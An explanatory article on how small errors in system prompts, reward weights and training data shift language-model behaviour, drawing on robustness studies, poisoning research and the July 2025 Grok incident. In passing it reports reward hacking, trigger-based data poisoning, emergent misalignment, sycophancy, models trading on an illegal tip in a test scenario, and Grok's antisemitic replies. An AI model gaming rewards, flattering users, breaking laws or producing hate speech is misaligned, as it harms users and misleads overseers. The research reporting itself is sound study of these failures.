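# Do small errors in instructions or training signals cause small or large changes in AI behaviour?

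## What counts as a small error and a proportionate response

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers shape its behaviour with instructions, example answers and scores rather than programming it line by line, and people make mistakes in all three. An instruction may have a typo, a few examples may be wrong, or a scoring rule may give politeness slightly too much weight. Some of these errors leave the model's behaviour unchanged, others change it slightly, and occasionally one changes it far more than its size would suggest. To predict which will happen, we first need to know where the error is, in what sense it is small, and how the model should have responded to it.

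### Where developers set behaviour

The text that a language model receives is called the prompt. In a customer-service assistant, it includes the customer's question and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the software places before every conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the system prompt in its own apps to supply the current date and to encourage habits such as a fixed format for code. Businesses that build on Claude write their own system prompts. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's public description of how it wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline whose system prompt includes the instruction "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The airline presumably does not want to seem to be predicting delays.

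A slip in that line affects every customer, while a customer's own typo affects one conversation. An instruction's authority also depends on its source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which each instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the one with more authority when two conflict.

Unlike prompting, training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with answers they consider good, then adjust the parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. The airline might use old customer questions with the replies its staff gave. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) cites about 10,000 examples for an early recipe and about a million for a later one.

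In reinforcement learning, the model has no correct answer to copy. It writes replies, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable and low-scoring kinds less probable. Lambert explains the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. Its state is the current temperature, its action is to switch the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its policy is the rule it follows, such as "heater on below 70". In general, a policy gives a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the state is usually the prompt *x*, the action is the whole reply *y*, and the policy π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that reply to that prompt. Training searches for a policy with a high average reward, usually with a penalty for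 moving far from the starting model.

In the simplest case of a proportionate response, a thermostat's designer types 71 instead of 70 and the room ends up about a degree too warm.

Nobody can write down everything an airline wants from a conversation, so the training reward only approximates it. The true reward *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score the designer cares about, and the proxy reward *R̃*(*x*, *y*) is the score that training uses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference *R* − *R̃* the proxy gap, and finds one whether the proxy comes from human ratings, another model's ratings or automatic checks such as software tests. The proxy is often a mixture of signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the company's considerations,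 and notes that the relative weights of the reward signals shape the model's behaviour. Suppose the airline wants correctness to count for 0.7 of the reward and the customer's rating for 0.3, but an engineer enters 0.6 and 0.4.

Mistakes in a prompt are quicker to repair than mistakes in training. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night as a stopgap. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

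### Four meanings of "small"

A perturbation is a small, describable change or error in a prompt, a reward or a training set. "Small" is ambiguous because the same error can be tiny by one measure and huge by another.

The obvious way to measure an error in a prompt is to count the characters that differ. Researchers often use edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the text. This measures surface changes and little else. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogued 68 edits, most of them meant to keep the meaning, and had a language model compare the meaning of 313 before-and-after pairs. Edit distance was only loosely related to the model's verdict, with a rank correlation of −0.37. Model-written rewrites changed around half the characters, yet the judge still tended to read them as the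 same question. The judge was imprecise. It accepted about two thirds of the edits that should have kept the meaning as having done so, and 15% of those that changed the content.

A small change in wording can also cause a large change in meaning. In a test set from *Invariant Atoms* (2026), changing one word turns a request to describe the hunting behaviour of domestic cats into a request to describe their sleeping behaviour. The paper therefore sorts edits by the meaning that results in context, regardless of their linguistic form. Models also process text as tokens rather than words. A misspelling that a person would hardly notice can break one familiar token into several rare ones, so the input may have changed more for the model than for the reader.

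In a training set, "small" usually means a low share. If an airline's training set has 10,000 examples and ten give wrong answers about baggage, the share is 0.1%. Adding 90,000 correct examples lowers it to 0.01% without removing any of the wrong answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments with examples planted to make a model misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The attack took nearly the same number of planted examples for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. The absolute count also mattered more than the percentage in fine-tuning. These were deliberate attacks in which every planted example taught the same behaviour, and ten unrelated honest mistakes may well have a different effect, but a low percentage is still weak evidence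 that errors will do little harm.

The error in a reward has two competing measures, the worst case and the average. The worst case is the largest difference between true and proxy reward on any reply. If correctness and customer rating both run from 0 to 1, the engineer's wrong weights change the reward by 0.1 times the difference between the two scores, so the error is never more than 0.1. If the two scores differ by 0.2 on average, the average error is 0.02.

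The engineer might instead set the right weights but have a bug in the scoring program that awards 100 extra points to any reply containing "full refund approved". The assistant currently writes that phrase once in 100,000 replies, so the bug adds 100 / 100,000 = 0.001 to the average reward. This is a twentieth of the misweighting's average effect, but the bug's worst-case effect is a thousand times larger than the misweighting's. The average covers only the replies the assistant writes today, and training is about to change those replies.

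Earlier theory assumed a fixed ceiling on the difference between the true reward and its proxy, |*R* − *R̃*| ≤ *c* in every situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found no such ceiling in many realistic cases of reward hacking, where a model scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Their own definition of a proxy requires only that the two rewards correlate over the situations and actions that some "base policy" produces. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars move as they do under human drivers. The definition does not limit the error in situations that those drivers rarely or never create.

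A large error can also be harmless. If a scoring program adds five points to every reply, its average error and worst-case error are both five points, but the ranking of replies doesn't change. Wang and colleagues accordingly call a reward misspecified when the proxy doesn't preserve the true reward's ordering.

### The response an error calls for

A model should react to some small changes in its instructions. Consider three slips in the airline's instruction about the weather. If "discuss" loses an *s*, the meaning is unchanged and the assistant should behave exactly as before. If "current" drops out, the ban widens from today's weather to weather in general, so the assistant should now also decline a question about Lisbon in July, but otherwise behave as before. If "not" drops out, the instruction is reversed, and the behaviour should reverse too. Dropping "current" removes more letters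 than dropping "not", but calls for a smaller change in behaviour because it changes the meaning less.

The airline dropped the "not" by accident, so a model that reverses its behaviour follows the text but not the airline's intention. Sometimes the wording reveals the mistake. "Do discuss current weather conditions even if asked to" is odd enough that a new employee would check. Often there is no such clue, and the model has only the words to go by. A proportionate response therefore has to match the change in what the prompt conveys, including any hints that someone has made a mistake.

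Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested whether models draw these distinctions. They gave six mid-2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 50 programming problems with altered descriptions, and ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original problems. A program that still passed had ignored the alteration. When the alteration swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs failed the original tests. This figure overstates how often the models responded to the change, because a program that is simply broken also fails those tests, and the models failed roughly 8–15% of the unaltered problems.

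The same models still solved the original problem in about 85% of cases when most of the description was deleted, largely because a descriptive function name remained as a clue. It is not obvious that this is desirable. A customer-service assistant that guesses the missing half of its instructions is useful when it guesses correctly, but it may also guess wrong. Ismailov and Asanova class the deletions as noise that a model may ignore or ask about, yet they count the high pass rate as excessive robustness.

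With training errors, a developer can at least say how far the assistant's behaviour should change. Slightly wrong weights should make the assistant no more than slightly too eager to please, and ten wrong answers about baggage in the training data should cause, at most, some wrong answers on that topic.

### Magnitude, breadth and severity

"How much did the behaviour change?" bundles together three features of the response that can come apart.

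Magnitude is the amount of change in the behaviour the error concerned, such as how many baggage questions the assistant now gets wrong or how often it now discusses the weather. Even this is easy to undercount. Tran describes an edit that swaps easily confused words in multiple-choice questions. Around fifty of each model's answers changed, but its average score hardly moved because the edit broke some correct answers and happened to fix some wrong ones. An airline that tracked only monthly accuracy would miss such changes.

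Breadth is the number of unrelated settings in which behaviour changes. An assistant that learned a wrong suitcase limit and also became careless about refunds would show a broad response to a narrow error. Askell and Carlsmith worry that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did not serve the person, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about meeting people's needs, and carry that trait into other situations. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of training and report no experiment. But since 2025 researchers have documented an extreme form, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of faulty examples produces misbehaviour in many unrelated settings.

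Severity is the harm that a change in behaviour causes. An assistant that starts opening every message with "Ahoy" has changed all of its replies without hurting anyone. Telling one diabetic passenger to pack insulin in the hold, where it can freeze, changes a single reply but could harm that passenger. A developer who tracks only magnitude, measured here by the number of replies changed, will wrongly rank the greeting as worse.

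### Damped, proportionate and threshold curves

A single error and its outcome are weak evidence of how a model responds to error in general. Finding that out requires varying the amount of error and observing the behaviour, much as toxicologists vary the dose of a poison. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* describes a dose-response relationship as the link between the amount of exposure to an agent and the likelihood and severity of the harm. For an AI model, the dose can be the number of typos, the error in a reward weight, the share of wrong examples, or the strength of training on a fixed error. The response can be any of the features above.

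A damped curve stays nearly flat, so twenty typos in the system prompt change the model's behaviour hardly more than one does. A flat curve is desirable for typos, but when the meaning of the instructions changes, it shows that the model is not following them. A proportionate curve climbs steadily, so twice as many wrong baggage answers in training produce roughly twice as many wrong baggage replies. The agency's linear method for carcinogens uses this kind of curve, with risk equal to exposure times a constant slope, so no dose above zero is entirely safe. A threshold curve is flat up to some level and then rises sharply. A developer sees no warning below that level, and the first few errors above it cause most of the damage.

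Distinguishing a steep straight-line response from a threshold requires measurements at low doses, which are often missing. Toxicologists then extrapolate below their data, choosing the curve's shape based on what they know about how the substance acts in the body. AI training experiments have the same problem. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that accuracy and safety both dropped dramatically when 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. Either a steep straight line from zero or a threshold at 3% could produce that drop, but only the straight line predicts harm for an airline whose training data contains 1% bad examples.

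The shape of the curve also depends on which response is plotted. According to the agency's guide, the same substance may follow one curve for weight loss and another for death. Similarly, adding wrong baggage answers to the training data could increase baggage errors linearly, while the assistant's behaviour on every other subject stayed the same up to some number of examples and then broke down.

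## Changes of wording that leave the meaning intact

Suppose the airline's engineer replaces a colon in the system prompt with a dash, or a passenger misspells "baggage" as "bagage". Neither difference changes what anyone is asking for, so the assistant's behaviour should stay the same, and any change in it is too large. Such differences are convenient to study because researchers know the right response in advance.

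### How a typo reaches the answer

A typo changes the tokens the model receives. For example, "baggage" may be a single token and "bagage" two or three. A capital letter or an extra space can also change the tokens, while a paraphrase swaps some tokens and keeps the rest. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and recalculates those lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. It uses the list at the last position, called the hidden state, to score every token that could come next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

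All of this is continuous arithmetic, so a slightly different hidden state gives slightly different probabilities. The output can change abruptly at the end, when the software has to pick one token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one. Suppose a passenger asks whether a pushchair travels free, and the assistant gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%. A typo that lowers the score of "yes" by 0.1 relative to "no" changes the split to 48.5% and 51.5%, and the answer flips. If "yes" had started at 95%, the same typo would have lowered it to 94.5%, and the answer would have stayed the same.

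With sampling, the software instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The typo in the close case would then change the share of "yes" answers by 2.5 percentage points. Greedy decoding can turn that small shift into a different answer, but only when two options are nearly tied. The effect can also grow in longer replies, because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues. An opening "Yes" in place of "No" affects every sentence after it.

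This leaves open why a typo should move the hidden state far enough to matter. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log-probability of the correct answer *y* as a smooth function of the hidden state *h*. They approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which amounts to following a straight line away from the original prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much the log-probability can change:

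|Δ log π(*y*)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(*y*)‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

The first factor on the right is the gradient, or how steeply the log-probability changes with the hidden state. The second is the distance between the hidden states that the two wordings produce. With a gradient of 0.01 and a distance of 70, for example, the log-probability could change by up to 0.7, enough to double or halve the probability.

Liu and Chu found that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart as they pass through the layers, whereas image classifiers tend to pull pictures of the same class together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between such prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. In a model with 4 billion parameters, typos pushed the hidden states furthest apart, followed by stray spaces and punctuation,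 and then by synonyms, which leave most tokens intact.

This explanation is incomplete because an upper limit shows how far a probability could move, which may be much further than it does move. The straight-line approximation is also only reliable over short distances, and 70 may not be short. The comparison with image classifiers is not exact either. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, and two such vectors can't be more than 2 apart, so the language models' distances must be on another scale. Their better evidence comes from an intervention, in which sensitivity fell when they forced the hidden states of two wordings to coincide at a chosen layer.

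### Seventy-six points from formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed how much a prompt's layout can change a language model's accuracy. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying the separators, spaces, capitals and option numbering but keeping the worked examples the same. For each task, they calculated the performance spread, which is the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst.

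With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of worked examples. The largest reported gap with LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. On one task, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. With 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B, the largest open model in the study. Testing more formats can widen this gap but cannot narrow it, so the results for ten and 320 formats are not comparable.

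Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes steadily as formatting edits accumulate. They built chains of three formats, each a single edit away from the previous one, and found that accuracy steadily rose or fell along about 33% of the chains. That is the rate expected by chance, because two of the six possible orders of three numbers steadily rise or fall. An engineer who finds that one edit lowers accuracy therefore cannot tell whether a second will lower it further or undo the loss.

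### How much of the change is in the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, objected that many of these swings come from how researchers score answers. A program that compares words may mark a correct paraphrase wrong. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of having it write an answer freely. Sclar and colleagues used this method for most of their results.

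Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the replies by the usual rules, where these existed, and also with a second language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning. Under the usual rules, Gemma-2-9B's score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the replies, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

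*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) studied the same problem in 140,000 replies from four models. The index is again the best accuracy minus the worst, here across five "wrappers" that ask for the answer in different forms, such as plain text or JSON, a structured format that software can read. It averaged 76.3 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of Phi-4's gap came from replies that the scoring program could not read. The JSON wrapper forbade Markdown, a system of formatting marks, but Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its JSON replies with a Markdown code marker. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of its JSON replies, and accuracy fell to 0.7%. Mehta also capped every reply at 24 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning when a wrapper asks for it before the answer.

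Whether this is an artefact depends on how the reply is used. A passenger would ignore a stray code marker, but an airline's booking system might reject the message. Phi-4 had also not followed an explicit instruction, so the score reflected a real failure, though not a lack of knowledge.

In contrast to Hua and colleagues' findings, *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing option probabilities gave steadier results than matching greedily decoded written answers. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 with written answers. The prompts contained two worked examples in the same format as the question, which may have shown the model what an answer should look like.

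Some sensitivity also remains with better scoring. Hua and colleagues had people grade the replies to 300 questions, each asked through all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same every time. The other 27% got a right answer from some templates and a wrong one from others, though the researchers read the result as evidence that templates matter little. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% got the same verdict every time. These flips don't show in the average when gains and losses cancel, as they did in Tran's word-swapping test, so a steady average is little reassurance to a passenger who asks only one question.

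The judge is also a language model, so its scores may depend on how its own instructions are worded. Hua and colleagues got almost identical results from two different judges, which is reassuring, but they did not report rewording the judges' instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) have since built a benchmark for this problem in *JudgeSense*. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the scores that five judges with similarly worded instructions give the same answer.

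### Larger models and damaged words

Formatting is less of a problem in larger models. Across ten tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Some tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points in the two larger models.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of edit on more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Its word-level edits include typos, split or merged words and missing function words such as "the". Padding adds spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt, and augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. In nearly every case checked, the edited question kept all the information needed to answer it. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost to the most damaging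 edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the score of the smallest of these models by more than 20 points and GPT-5's by less than one, while damaged words lowered both scores by almost the same amount. This partly reconciles Seleznyov and colleagues, who conclude that scale improves robustness, with Romanou and colleagues, who conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as the rest. Seleznyov and colleagues changed only the format, and large models have become much better at handling such changes. Romanou and colleagues also damaged the words, which large models handle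 only slightly better.

These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of the variation may be chance, and choosing the worst edit from each group tends to favour edits that scored badly partly by chance. Typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2%. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning. But when Claude reasoned step by step before answering, the most damaging word-level edits still lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without that reasoning.

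Romanou and colleagues also scored each answer to individual questions 1 if correct and 0 if not, then split the variance of those scores into two parts. The first comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model, and the second from questions whose result depends on the wording. A question adds the maximum to the second part, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, when the model gets it right in half its versions, and nothing when the model gets it right in all of them. Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each test was run only once.

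As the number of typos per prompt rose, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily. Accuracy changed less regularly as padding increased, which is consistent with the results Sclar and colleagues got from chains of formats. Combining two kinds of edit usually did more harm than one kind alone, and some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45%.

Paraphrases are harder to judge, because a rewording may change the meaning more than its author intended. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on reworded questions. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, while rearranging sentences lowered them by 1.64. In the paper's own example, though, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Abraham Maslow's theory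 of motivation, so a psychology student might hesitate too. Part of the 7.72-point drop is therefore a reasonable response to questions that had become less clear.

The paper also reports that larger models were not consistently more robust. This is partly because some smaller models had little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it started at 25.7%, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

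### Voting and plainer prompts

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still make it less sensitive to the choice of prompt template. Seleznyov and colleagues asked a model the same question using several templates and took the most common answer. This majority vote reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. The method requires one model call per template.

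An older version of the method, called a template ensemble, averages the probabilities instead of counting votes. It reduced spread in four of eight small models but also lowered accuracy, because one bad template can distort an average more than a vote, in which it counts only once.

Another method, batch calibration, corrects for a format that biases the model towards one answer. Suppose the airline sorts messages into complaints and questions, and some layout makes "complaint" more probable for every message. Calibration averages each label's log-probability over a batch of messages and subtracts that average from the label's log-probability for each message. This reduced spread in six of the eight small models and required almost no extra computation. But it relies on the labels being roughly balanced. After a cancelled flight, nearly every message may really be a complaint, and the correction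 would then cause some complaints to be labelled as questions. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the examples, calibration's performance worsened more than any other method's. Fine-tuning on varied formats reduced spread in only one of the eight models.

The wording of the prompt can make performance more consistent too. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that those with higher average scores also had less variable scores. The more consistent prompts used the technical terms of their field and spelled out the action required. For the airline, that would favour "issue a refund to the original payment card" over "sort out the money". Automatically rewriting prompts this way cut the variance in code-writing performance by 40.7%.

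The link between high scores and stability may be partly arithmetic, since a score of 95% can't rise much. A rewrite that adds constraints also gives the model more information, so the improvement may come partly from a clearer request. The improvement is still useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model treats two wordings with the same content.

### When the answer is a decision

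A model's accuracy on exam questions is a limited guide to what it will do when it can act. For *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, put seven models in the role of a trading agent at a company facing bankruptcy. The agent receives an illegal tip about a coming merger and must decide whether to trade on it. Aithos wrote 36 versions of the scenario with different names, punctuation and phrasing, and ran each one 300 times per model.

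Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip throughout. The other four models were erratic. Llama-3.3-70B's lowest and highest violation rates differed by 88.7 percentage points. Some versions were complete rewrites that also altered small details, such as the size of a loss, but changing the company's name alone had a large effect. Llama-3.3-70B broke the law in 43.0% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Chance cannot explain the gap, since each name had 300 runs. A scoring program that misses paraphrases cannot explain it either, because the measured outcome was whether the model made the trade.

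The change of name multiplied the odds of a violation by ten, from about 0.75 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. The same increase would be invisible in a model that almost always refuses. If its violation rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a test of 300 runs would almost certainly show no violations under either name. The absence of violations in the three models shows that they were far from the tipping point in this scenario, but the wording may still have changed their underlying probabilities.

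It is still unclear which kinds of rewording most affect behaviour such as dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In mid-2026, researchers took seven prompts from alignment evaluations, which test for such traits, and reworded them in 26 ways. They gave the reworded prompts to 14 models and measured dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. The researchers expected changes of tone and framing to have more effect than typos and formatting, but the results did not show this pattern. Nor were more capable models generally less affected by rewording. For almost every model, sycophancy scores differed more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording, but not consistently in one direction.

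The exception was hypothetical framing, which reliably increased sycophancy, especially in some weaker Llama models. The experiment could easily have missed smaller patterns because it used so few original prompts and ran each variation only four times. Hypothetical framing may also change a prompt's meaning, since someone who asks what a person should do in an imagined situation may reasonably expect a different reply than someone who is actually in it.

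### Whether people are steadier

People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same altered instructions to human annotators and to five open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, and no one saw more than one version of a task. Each model answered 100 times.

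Li and colleagues compared two versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the labels appear in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, but this difference can't establish that people were more sensitive, because the human proportions were based on ten answers and the models' on 100, and proportions from smaller samples vary much more by chance. The variation between edits is more informative. The standard deviation of the divergence was only 0.03 for people but 0.14 for the models, so some edits had little effect on the models and others had a large one.

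New labels affected both people and models, which is reasonable, since a different set of options changes the question. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed label order affected people less than models. But in their statistical tests, reversing the labels still detectably changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling the labels detectably changed their answers in the emotion task. Eight of the 18 edits had effects that were significant at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one.

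## Small mistakes in what an instruction says

A line that says something new should change the assistant's behaviour, while a stray colon should not. If the engineer adds "Match the customer's tone" to the system prompt to make the assistant friendlier, it should become chattier with chatty passengers. But the line also covers passengers who swear at the assistant. The engineer probably didn't consider them, and the model has to respond to them somehow.

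Models tend to change more than they are asked to, even when the request is clear. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, for instance to make one slightly more formal. They scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treated the four scores as a point in space. The requested change is then a direction from the original text to the requested one. Miscalibration means going too far, or not far enough, in that direction. A side effect is movement at right angles to it, measured as a share of the total movement. For Llama-3.3-70B the median share was 0.718, which puts the actual change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Telling models not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Some of the extra movement may be harmless, since a human editor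 who makes a text harder to read will often make it more formal as well.

### A line that brings a character with it

Models learn from human writing, where a style of speaking goes with particular opinions, targets and kinds of joke. An instruction to use the style may therefore make those more likely too. This is one possible explanation for Grok's behaviour in July 2025. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where it replies to users who tag it.

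Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update accidentally added eleven retired instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed active for 16 hours. Some were mundane, such as a ban on links. xAI tested variations of the prompt to find the cause and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

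*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report on Michigan Public's site, describes the result. Grok named itself after a video-game version of Hitler. It accused an X user of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, pointed to the user's Jewish surname, and produced antisemitic stereotypes when people asked what it meant. When someone asked which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with "this problem", it answered Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

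None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to follow the earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. They also reinforced any leanings users had already brought out. Each hateful reply became part of the thread, and Grok was supposed to reflect the thread's tone in its next reply. The same instruction might have produced only banter in a thread about football, so a test on ordinary posts could easily have missed the danger.

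xAI stopped Grok's replies on 8 July, deleted the retired lines, reworked the surrounding software and published the new prompt. As The Decoder reported, the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims, but only with empirical evidence to support them.

How much a single line can do is hard to tell from this case, because xAI had also changed Grok's regular system prompt the weekend before. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect views that it could substantiate. xAI removed the second of these instructions on 8 July, so it probably overlapped with the retired lines for much of the 16 hours. NPR's report attributes the behaviour to the weekend change, while xAI's statement attributes it to the retired lines. The statement gives no figures from xAI's tests that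 would settle the matter.

The model and the posts mattered too. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. He also said xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, where conspiracy theories are common. Another model given the same three lines might only have been rude. Many of the users were trying to provoke Grok, and Musk called it "too compliant to user prompts". The news reports quote the worst replies without counting the ordinary ones, so they don't show how often Grok behaved this way.

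In a New York Times experiment without the provocation, reporters gave Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt, but said the left under the 6 July prompt, which invited politically incorrect answers. By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. A few short lines had changed most of the answers, many in the opposite direction to the one Musk wanted.

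An instruction about one subject can also affect conversations about others. In May 2025, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the chatbot repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else (BBC, *Musk's AI firm deletes posts after chatbot praises Hitler*, 2025).

### What the prompt leaves out

Grok had more problems in July with questions its instructions did not cover. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced xAI's account of them. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion on a topic, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the instructions requiring answers to come from Grok's own independent analysis.

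*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested more ordinary omissions, which are the most common kind. It used 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the selection rotated so that every requirement was present in some prompts and missing from others. Scripts and a language model checked whether replies from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met each requirement. The language model's judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

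Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which replies met it by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time, but in the worst case the rate dropped by 93.1%. Without being told, the models met 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. If the airline forgot to ask for summaries and for visa reminders on international bookings, its customers would probably still get the summaries, but the reminders might almost disappear.

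A prompt that leaves out a requirement may cause no problems until the model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for requirements the prompt stated. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for replies that were easy to skim, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely to produce them than its May version.

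Spelling out every requirement causes errors of its own when the list is long. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o's rate fell to 85.0%, so an average reply missed nearly three of them. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. Adding a line about visas may therefore make a model less likely to follow the one about baggage. By searching for the requirements worth stating, Yang and colleagues raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

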